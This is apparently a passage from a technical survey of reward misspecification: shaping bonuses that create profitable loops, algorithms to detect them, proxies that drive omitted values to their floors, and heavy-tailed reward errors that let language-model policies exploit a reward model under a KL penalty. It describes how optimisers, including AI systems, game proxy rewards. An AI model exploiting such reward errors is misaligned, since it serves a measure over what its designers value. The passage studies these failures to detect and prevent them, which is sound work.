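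Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a single lap may still earn something. At g = 0.99, the first right-left lap in the corridor collects bonuses of 3.06 − 0.99 × 2.91, or about 0.18. The agent's bonuses add up to 9 whether it paces forever or walks to the goal, so pacing gives it no advantage.

The proof holds only if the potential Φ is bounded. If Φ could grow along a path as fast as g^T shrinks, the last term would never vanish, and the agent could earn more by moving to states of ever higher potential. In tasks that end, designers usually set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise the last term could differ between endings, and the agent could gain by choosing one over another. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes, Ng and colleagues re-established a result with roots in 1975 work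 by Porteus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is, in one sense, necessary. As *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem, for any bonus without this form, there are some transition probabilities and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. Such a bonus may still do no harm in a particular problem. In the corridor at g = 0.99, the one-sided bonus of 3 leaves the best policy unchanged when the reward at the goal is 100. If that reward were 40, walking to the goal would still be best without the bonus, but with the bonus, pacing would return about 51 and walking to the goal about 45. Anyone who uses a one-sided bonus therefore has to check it again whenever the rewards, the discount factor or the environment change.

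The original necessity proof assumes that any state might lead to any other. This is often unrealistic, since a designer may know, for example, that a robot cannot jump across a room. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that the condition remains necessary even when the designer knows much more about which transitions are possible. Their main assumption is that if a state has two possible successors, the agent might be able to choose between them. For example, knowing that the world is a grid, but not where its walls are, does not necessarily make any other kind of bonus safe.

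Jenner and colleagues also give a local test that needs no optimiser. It compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end, since a potential-based bonus must give the same discounted total on both routes in a pair. From the second square of the corridor, going right and then left earns the one-sided bonus of 3 on the first step. Going left and then right earns it on the second step, so it is discounted to 3g, or 2.97 at g = 0.99. The difference proves that the bonus isn't potential-based. If the totals match for every such pair, the bonus is potential-based, provided that any two first steps from the same state can lead to a common state one step later. A map full of dead ends may not meet this condition.

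The guarantee covers only which policies are best, so a learner may still fail to find them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that several learning algorithms make the same updates with a shaping reward as they would without it if the potential were added to their initial value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and a poor guess can mislead exploration.

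Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw two such failures with potential-based bonuses. On the wall task, when the potential used the shortest path to the goal and the agent had a smaller view, 3 of 10 runs never learned and ended in loops, compared with none of the 10 runs without a bonus. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones. A potential that is negative away from the goal gives a small reward for every step, even for standing still, and they suspected that this reward caused the loops. When they shifted the potential to turn the reward into a penalty, 2 of 10 runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown. On the lava task, the potential of final states was set to zero, so the agent earned a bonus for stepping into lava. With the straight-line potential and the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava,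 compared with 23% without a bonus. Dying was never the best policy, but the agent took longer to learn this with the bonus.

### Searching a deterministic problem for loops

If a reward is not potential-based, a designer can search for profitable loops before training. When an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, the problem can be represented as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions, each labelled with its reward. Reversing the sign of every reward turns a profitable loop into a cycle with a negative total, which the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can detect.

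The algorithm starts with a score of 0 at every state. In each round, it goes through all edges. If an edge leads from s to s′ with reward r, and the score of s plus r is higher than the score of s′, that sum becomes the new score of s′. With n states, a path that never repeats a state has at most n − 1 steps. So if some score still rises in round n, the path behind it must contain a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero. The designer can recover the loop by recording which edge last raised each score and following these edges backwards. The number of operations is at most about the number of states times the number of edges.

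This search should use undiscounted rewards, so that in the corridor it finds the loop worth +1 whatever g the learner uses, including g = 0.99, where the loop is harmless for now. It should cover only states that the agent can reach from its starting position.

### Loops that depend on chance

When outcomes are random, a cycle with a positive total may be worthless. Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin toss as often as it likes, gaining 1 for heads and losing 2 for tails. Betting, getting heads and returning to the table is a cycle worth +1, but the agent can't choose to repeat it, and on average it loses 0.5 per toss. Chance can also force an agent out of a loop. If each lap earns 1 and then has a 1% chance of ending the task, the agent completes 100 laps on average, so its expected total is 100 rather than infinite.

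*Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) treats these problems by looking for end components. An end component is a set of states, with some allowed actions in each. The allowed actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in it to any other. If an agent runs forever under any policy, the states and actions it keeps repeating form an end component with probability 1, so any total that grows without limit must grow inside one.

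A maximal end component is one that no larger end component contains. A polynomial-time algorithm finds them all by splitting the states into groups whose members can all reach each other, deleting every action that might leave its group, removing states with no actions left, and repeating until nothing changes. The coin-toss table is an end component. The lap with a 1% chance of ending isn't one, because its only action might leave its group.

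The next step is to compute the highest mean payoff in each maximal end component, meaning the highest average reward per step that a policy can sustain in the long run. Linear programming does this. Let x(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, and

maximise Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a)·x(s, a) for every s′, with x ≥ 0 and Σ x(s, a) = 1.

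The equation for s′ requires the agent to leave that state as often as it enters it. The requirement that the shares sum to 1 only sets the scale, so the problem is again to find an improving ray, with x as its direction. In the corridor's solution, the agent steps right half the time and left half the time, and the maximum reward is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5 per step.

If the highest mean payoff is positive, the component is a pumping end component, meaning that some policy can stay there while its accumulated reward goes to infinity with probability 1. Baier and colleagues show that the converse also holds, and that a policy that always takes the same action in the same state can achieve this growth. Such a policy shows a designer which actions make up the loop. If the highest mean payoff is negative, every policy that stays in the component loses reward without limit.

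Otherwise harmless loops can become exploitable when the score is averaged only over runs that reach the goal. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) studies this average. Suppose each lap earns 1 and has a 1% chance of ending in failure. A policy that plans 10,000 laps before heading for the goal will almost always fail, but its rare successes total at least 10,000, and the failures are excluded from the average. Planning more laps raises this average further, so it has no upper limit. The paper's test first looks for end components with positive reward, then merges each remaining end component into a single state and searches for positive cycles. Anyone who reports average scores only for completed episodes should include the search for positive cycles.

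### When the best average is zero

A highest mean payoff of exactly zero is harder to interpret. It may mean that every cycle in the component has a total reward of zero. The running total then stays within fixed limits, as it would in the corridor with potential-based bonuses and no penalty per step. Baier and colleagues call such a component a zero end component.

It may also mean that the component offers a fair gamble. Suppose a coin toss now earns +1 or −1, and the agent can leave for the goal at any time. After any fixed number of tosses, its expected total is 0. But if it keeps betting until it is 1,000 ahead and then leaves, its expected total on reaching the goal is 1,000, because a fair coin will eventually bring it there with probability 1. The same is true of a target of a million or any larger number, so the objective has no upper limit even though no policy has a positive average.

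This strategy requires unlimited credit and unlimited memory for the running total, and the expected number of tosses is infinite. If the agent also had to leave whenever its debt reached some limit, its expected total would be 0 again. Gambles like this therefore matter for proofs that an objective is bounded, but much less for a real agent with finite credit and time.

Baier and colleagues give an algorithm that tells the two cases apart. It decides whether an end component is weight-divergent, meaning that some policy makes the total rise above every number at some point, with probability 1, even if it later falls again:

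1. Compute the highest mean payoff and a policy that achieves it. If the payoff is positive the component is weight-divergent, and if it is negative the component is not.
2. If it is zero, look at the sets of states in which this policy ends up circulating. If one of them contains a cycle with a non-zero total, the policy is gambling there, and the component is weight-divergent.
3. Otherwise each of these sets is a zero end component. If one of them makes up the whole component, the total stays bounded.
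4. If not, flatten one of these sets, find the maximal end component that remains, and start again with that.

Flattening is necessary because the policy from step 1 may have stayed in a zero loop when an equally good gamble was available elsewhere in the component. All routes between two states of a zero end component have the same total reward. The algorithm can therefore choose one state as a hub and give each of the others a single move to the hub, worth that total. It then makes all exits start from the hub and adjusts their rewards so that the agent can still pass through and leave with the same total as before. The agent can no longer circle there. Each flattening removes one state-action pair, so the number of rounds is limited and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

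Baier and colleagues' results imply that, in a task where every state can reach the goal, the highest expected total reward on reaching the goal is finite exactly when no reachable end component is weight-divergent. This highest total is taken over only the policies that reach the goal with probability 1.

### Large state spaces and intended loops

All of these searches require a finite model with known transitions and rewards. Polynomial time here means polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. A system with 20 variables that take 10 values each has 10^20 states. Many simulators can sample what happens next but contain no list of states or probabilities. A designer can estimate a model from such samples, but the search result then applies only to the estimated model.

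Repeated states may also be hard to find. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020), a paper on planning algorithms, notes that exact loops are rare in large state spaces. A bicycle's position, speed and lean vary continuously, so two laps would hardly ever pass through exactly the same state, and a search for exact repeats in a log of rides would probably miss the circles. Dividing the states into cells makes the laps visible, but it can also create loops that don't exist. If each lap uses 0.1% of a robot's battery and a cell covers 10%, a lap can start and end in the same cell, so it may appear to be repeatable forever. When there are infinitely many states, a total can also grow without any repetition, as in a savings account that pays interest and has a new balance every year.

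In these settings it's easier to prevent a loop than to detect one. A designer needs only a bonus's formula, a bounded Φ and the right value at final states to confirm that the bonus has the potential form. A bonus of this form adds no profitable loop, but the original reward may already contain one.

The tests above would also flag profitable loops that the task is meant to reward. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* test environments reward an agent for moving quickly around a circle. The can-collecting robot from the first section has a pumping end component because it can search and recharge forever, which is what its owner wants.

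If an added bonus may be causing the problem, a designer can run the same test on the original reward to see whether the loop still yields a positive total. In the corridor, a lap earns +1 with the bonus and −2 without it, so the bonus is the cause. When there is no separate bonus to remove, as with the boat in a racing game that circled to hit the same targets, someone has to judge whether each lap should be rewarded. Each lap by the can robot removes another can from the office, but the bicycle's laps brought it no closer to the goal.

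## What happens to quantities the objective leaves out

An objective can pass every test for rays and loops and still do harm because it leaves out something people value. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a shirt company that minimises what it pays for textiles. The cheapest factory may have dangerous working conditions. No one can tell from the formula alone whether the company overlooked the workers or chose to ignore them.

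Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when such an omission does harm. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people value, and the true utility U rises with every attribute. The attributes draw on shared resources, so each state has a cost C(s) that also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the optimiser a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them, and the optimiser changes the state until the proxy is as high as possible.

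### Why the missing attributes end at their floors

If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum value. To see why, suppose one of them is still above its minimum.

1. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy stays the same, but the cost falls.
2. Use the saving to raise an attribute that is in the proxy. If the rise is small enough, the new state is still possible.
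3. The proxy is now higher than in the supposed final state, so the optimiser had not finished.

The argument applies to any optimiser that runs to completion, however much people value the missing attribute. It assumes that cutting an attribute never makes the others harder to achieve, which a critic could reasonably reject. For example, if a social network lets its community decay, users may leave and advertising revenue may fall. An optimiser of revenue would then keep the community only as healthy as it must be to retain those users.

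Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy is revenue plus engagement. Suppose that every floor is 0 and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement share the budget equally, at √50, or about 7.07 each. If the system shifts resources evenly, it passes through these states:

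| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises to 20, its maximum, and then falls. When the proxy reaches 14, users are still no worse off than at the start. As the proxy gains its last 0.14, true utility falls by 1.86, because cutting diversity and well-being from 1 to 0 frees only 2 of the 100 units of budget. An engineer who stopped the system once gains in the proxy became small would avoid the worst of the damage.

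### When the loss has no limit

The recommender's true utility never falls below 14.14 on this path. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which a low enough floor would make the final utility arbitrarily low, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out. For every number u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u, ignoring the floors, must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must give a state that is either impossible or worse than u, however low u is.

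The proof extends the argument about floors. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with utility at least u, one has the highest proxy value. Lowering a missing attribute slightly from that state frees resources that can raise the proxy above its value in any state with utility at least u, so the optimiser must end up with a utility no higher than u. Only a floor that rules out lowering the attribute can prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, some proxy and some path of optimisation avoid the loss.

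Strictly, the recommender doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions if its attributes can be negative. The square of −5 is as large as the square of 5, so pushing diversity below 0 would use up resources, and the optimiser would leave it at 0 even if the floor were −100. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) uses a constraint in which resource use always rises with each attribute, even below 0. The attributes x and y must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. With both floors at 0, the optimiser stops at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the floor of y is −100 instead, it stops at x = 4.32 and y = −100. The proxy gains 0.07, and the true utility falls from 4.25 to about −95.7.

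Compactness typically holds when each further unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the one before. It fails in another of Neth's examples, where x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x for a unit of y always raises true utility, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail. First, compactness doesn't guarantee harm at the floors that actually exist. With floors at 0, an optimiser that starts at (2, 2) raises the true utility from 4 to 4.25, while one that starts at (3, 3) lowers it from 6. Second, compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit. Neth uses an S-shaped curve to map x + y into the range from 0 to 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the proxy leads to the same poor corner, but the condition now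 fails because every possible state has a utility above 0. Neth suggests looking instead at the states where the true utility is highest. If those states keep some attribute omitted from the proxy above its floor, an optimiser that settles at the proxy's maximum can't end up in any of them.

The loss can therefore be unlimited only if true utility can fall without limit, but a bounded loss can still be catastrophic. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep the true reward between −1 and 1 and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimiser of almost any fixed proxy that scores only outcomes does far worse than an untrained agent. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the optimiser's capability by the right amount gives good results. In the recommender example, true utility similarly peaks when the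 proxy reaches 10.

### Including every attribute

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy may not be enough, because the designer also has to weight them correctly. Suppose the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement ten times the weight of the other two. The proxy's maximum is then at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where the true utility is 15.5, below the starting value of 16. With a weight of two instead of ten, the true utility at the proxy's maximum is 19.0.

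*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about such proxies. It assumes that each attribute has a bounded range, and it concerns the states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If any of these states has a true utility of η or less, then optimising some proxy that rises with every attribute will bring true utility to η or below. In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One such proxy is highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and a designer who gets the weights roughly right may never produce it.

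### Constraints, limited impact and updated proxies

A designer can also protect a missing attribute with a constraint. If the recommender must keep diversity and well-being at 3 or above, it ends at about (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3), with a true utility of 18.8. Both attributes end exactly at the minimum, as the theorem about floors predicts. Laufer and colleagues describe the same pattern in housing, where a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats tends to build the fewest allowed.

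Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a stricter version in which the optimiser may not change the missing attributes. Any increase in a suitable proxy then raises true utility by the same amount. But the recommender could not improve anything from (1, 1, 7, 7), because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. From (1, 1, 5, 5), it would go straight to the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5). In practice, it is difficult to hold the missing attributes constant when nobody has a list of them.

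Their other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. In the recommender, the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so it starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, a small enough increase in the proxy also raises the true utility. The designer then replaces the proxy before the state has moved too far. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all the sensitivities are equal, and the designer switches the optimiser off.

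This guarantee assumes that the optimiser wastes nothing. If the optimiser might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee can also end early. At (1, 1, 1, 9.85), where the true utility is only 12.85, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so a proxy limited to two of them has no guarantee of improvement.

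Combining the remedies solves this. At each step, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and holds the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the system could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state if the utility is concave and the cost is convex. The designer still has to judge how much each attribute currently matters, including those left out of the original proxy because they were too hard to measure, and the optimiser must not resist the updates.

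### Hackable pairs of rewards

The omitted-attribute model describes a state of the world, while reinforcement learning compares policies. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so hackability depends on which policies the agent can choose from. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. This proxy leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks one plan above another that the owner prefers.

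That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 10%, earns 0.1 from the two-room proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0, although the owner values it ten times as much. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If the policy set contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

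A policy's return is a weighted sum of its visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Unless the returns under two reward functions always rise and fall together, some small change in the policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because these sets still leave room for small changes.

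Their second theorem states that, for any finite set of policies and any reward, there is another reward that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair or treating them all as equal. The proof gradually changes the original reward towards its opposite and stops when the first pair of policies ties. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found that the theorem needs another condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any other reward either ranks them the same way, reverses them or makes them equal, so no such reward exists. The correction is minor, and most policy sets meet the extra condition.

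### Errors in a model of the world

An optimiser can also exploit a correct reward if it plans with an incorrect model of what its actions do. A world model is a learned estimate of the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy trained inside such a model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and earn high returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

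Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two transition models exploitable if, with the same reward, some policy has a higher return than another under one model and a lower return under the other. Skalse and colleagues' proof does not apply here because returns are not linear in the transition probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove the same result using the fact that returns are ratios of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. On any policy set with room for small changes, two models are exploitable unless both give the same ranking of all policies or one of them makes every policy equally good.

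The theorem about finite sets has no such counterpart. In the counterexample, one policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0, and a third always falls in between, whatever the transition probabilities are. All models therefore rank the three policies identically, so no two models have rankings that differ harmlessly. But no error in the model could mislead a planner about the ranking, so the example does not show that exploitation is unavoidable on finite sets.

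They then ask how large a reversal can be. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, after any action in any state. Each policy's return then differs between the models by at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h = 1/(1 − g)

is the effective planning horizon for discount factor g. If the models disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction, the errors in the two returns must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

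H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the planning horizon h is at most H, no reversal can be larger than ε in both directions. For ε = 1, the reward of one perfect step, H is 1 + 1/√δ. A model error δ of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

The bound is tight. For example, a robot might earn 1 for each step it stays upright and have two ways to walk, one completely safe and the other with a 1% risk of a permanent fall at each step. If the learned model swaps their risks, δ is 0.01. At a horizon of 11, the safe walk is worth 11 and the risky one 10, but the model reverses these values. At g = 0.99, the horizon is 100 and the values are 100 and about 50, so the same 1% error loses about half the return.

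Planning systems often look only a short way ahead. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planner that had to swing up a simulated two-link pendulum, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, probably because the planner looked only a few steps ahead and replanned after every step. The comparison covered one task and did not vary the horizon. The formula is hard to use with a learned model because δ is the worst error anywhere, so a single badly misjudged state can bring δ close to 1 and the safe horizon down to about 1 + ε.

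### How much is lost, and whether the optimiser gets there

These theorems support Laidlaw and colleagues' objection that the definition of hackability is too strict to be useful. Many of the reversals are also harmless. As Skalse and colleagues note, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it matters little that its proxy would rank that policy too low.

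One improvement is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two, the policy that scores best on the proxy and a trusted reference policy. The reference policy serves the same purpose as Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy.

Another is to bound the loss. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves that, if x* is the truly best choice and x̂ is the proxy's favourite,

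f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − highest value of f̂] + largest value of (f̂ − f),

where f is the true objective and f̂ the proxy. In the recommender, the first term is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. The second is 0, because the proxy only leaves out attributes that are never negative. The bound is therefore 5.86, exactly the amount lost compared with the best state. The two kinds of error matter differently. Underrating most choices does no harm if the proxy scores one good choice correctly, but overrating a single bad choice can be enough to ruin the result.

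A proxy's low average error is weak evidence that it is safe to optimise. Cross and colleagues prove that every objective in a large class of continuous objectives has a proxy that is nearly correct on all but a tiny share of states but still has its maximum at the worst state. They build this proxy by adding a thin spike to the true objective. They call the construction unnatural and don't estimate how often training would produce anything like it.

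A small error in the reward can also matter if the agent can collect it repeatedly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can earn a large reward M at its real goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives M/20 for an intermediate step where the agent can stay, the agent maximises its average proxy reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

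Whether an error does harm also depends on where optimisation starts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a bad output whose proxy reward is above the starting policy's average but below that of the best output. A perfect optimiser would not settle on this output, but training can stall near it if the starting policy produces it more often than the best output. A designer who keeps the reward but changes the starting policy therefore has to check again which errors are harmful.

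## Rare extreme rewards and the limits of staying close to a starting policy

Developers hope that the KL penalty keeps a language model close enough to its starting policy π₀ for the reward's errors to stay tolerable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this protection can fail. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error, and training maximises

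E[U] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

If U has a heavy tail under π₀, then for any target M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a divergence from π₀ below ε. The penalised objective is therefore unbounded for every β. If the true value has a light tail (one that isn't heavy), these policies also gain almost no true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

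### The price of a rare extreme reward

Suppose that under π₀ the chance that the proxy exceeds t is 1/t². An output that scores above one million then turns up once in 10^12 samples. Now take a policy that behaves like π₀ except that it produces such outputs with probability 10/t, or once in 100,000 samples. They add at least 10 to the average reward, because 1,000,000/100,000 = 10. (The true figure is about 20, because with this tail the average score above t is 2t.) If p = 10⁻⁵ is the new chance and q = 10⁻¹² the old one, the divergence is

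KL = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.00016 − 0.00001 = 0.00015 nats,

where a nat is the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural. Even with β = 10,000, the penalty would be only 1.5. The policy has made these outputs ten million times more likely, but the logarithm turns that factor into 16, and the divergence counts it only once in 100,000 samples.

If the tail is exponential, so that the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the logarithm of p/q is almost one million. Multiplied by 1/100,000, this gives a cost of about 10 nats. Choosing a higher t makes the change cheaper only if the tail is heavy:

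| Score level t | New chance of exceeding t | KL cost, tail 1/t² | KL cost, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

In general, if q(t) is the starting chance of exceeding t, a gain of c requires a KL divergence of roughly (c/t)·log(1/q(t)). For a heavy tail, log(1/q(t)) eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. This also holds for heavy tails that don't follow a power law. With q(t) = e^(−√t), for example, the change at one million requires about 0.01 nats.

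With an exponential tail, a policy can raise its average reward with less KL divergence by making many fairly high scores somewhat more likely than by picking out one extreme score. Even so, a gain of 10 requires at least 7.6 nats, and a limit of 0.00015 nats allows a gain of at most 0.017.

The same limit explains why true value hardly changes. If V is normally distributed with variance 1, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise its average by at most 0.017. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows more generally that if a reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, its gain grows at most like the square root of the divergence. If V is heavy-tailed too, true value could rise or fall by any amount even when the divergence is small.

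The result carries over to language models because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the probability of every text that scores above t is multiplied by the same factor, the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions of texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores.

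### What light tails guarantee

A standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, shows when a penalised objective is bounded. Its upper limit over all policies is

β·log E₀[e^(U/β)],

where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. For a heavy tail this is infinite at every β. For a normal distribution with variance s² it is always finite, and exceeds the starting average by s²/(2β). For the exponential tail e^(−t) it is finite only if β is greater than 1. A penalty that is too weak therefore leaves the objective unbounded, much as the workshop's profit had no limit while extra wood cost less than $2.50 a piece.

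A bounded objective may still have its maximum in the wrong place, but Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks to zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The tails must fall faster than any exponential, because otherwise there is no best policy at small β. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, it favours high values of each separately. Suppose V is normal with variance 1 and X is normal with variance 4. At β = 0.5, the best policy has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the starting policy and raises the proxy by an average of 10, of which 2 is true value.

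The tails matter even without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also analyse the rising threshold that Majka and El-Mhamdi use as a model of optimisation. If the true value V and the error X are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than V's, true value returns to its starting average. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, true value rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the error's tail determines whether further optimisation of a measure is useless or harmful.

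Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example showing that weaker conditions may not be enough. True value, V, is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from outputs with V between −1 and 1, because only those have any error. The paper gives the limit of true value as 0, but it should be 1, since within that range outputs with higher V need less error to reach a given proxy score. With either limit, true value stops rising while the proxy grows without bound.

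Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the same question for best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They assume true value is bounded. As N grows, the selected output's true value rises to its maximum if the proxy's errors are independent and normal, levels off above the average if they have exponential tails, and eventually falls back to the average if they are heavy-tailed. Even normal errors can make the selected output worse than a random one if they vary most where true value is lowest. In one simulated case where performance fell, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83.

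Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can happen when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normal, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

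N = exp((m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 samples. If the second standard deviation is 1.5, it happens at about 7 samples. A heavy tail can be harmless if it belongs to the correct answers. The effect depends on which outputs get the highest scores, and the shape of the whole score distribution doesn't show this.

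Among heavy-tailed errors, a lighter tail can be more harmful than a heavier one. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, where large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, the goal's value falls faster when the error's power-law tail is lighter.

### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues call them one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think training would more likely raise the proxy and the divergence together, in which case true value might also rise.

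A learning algorithm also has to sample an extreme output before it can reinforce that output. With the tail 1/t², a run that drew ten million samples from π₀ would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing a score above one million, but it would probably see a score of about 3,000. Raising the chance of exceeding 3,000 to 10/3,000 would add at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence from π₀ of about 0.03 nats. A tail this heavy could therefore cause trouble in a run of ordinary size, well before scores are extreme enough to bring the required divergence close to zero.

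Such scores would be easy to notice. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post by the same researchers, claimed that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the starting one. A reader objected in the post's discussion that training would have to sample the extreme outputs, so anyone who logged the rewards could find them as outliers. The researchers accepted this and changed "impossible" to "difficult". They still worry about future training methods that generalise to situations that didn't occur in training, or whose internal workings people can't inspect.

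Catastrophic Goodhart may be more likely when developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a fixed target. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large those errors are. Once the proxy is very high, the policy can raise it more by exploiting larger errors and letting quality fall back than by exploiting errors less often. They conclude that true value would probably end near its starting level, but they argue this from a toy model and do not prove it as a theorem.

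### Estimating the tail of a reward model

Kwa and colleagues also measured how heavy the tails of two open reward models are, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The second sample is more relevant because the theorem concerns the tail under the starting policy, and training doesn't start from a policy that writes random tokens.

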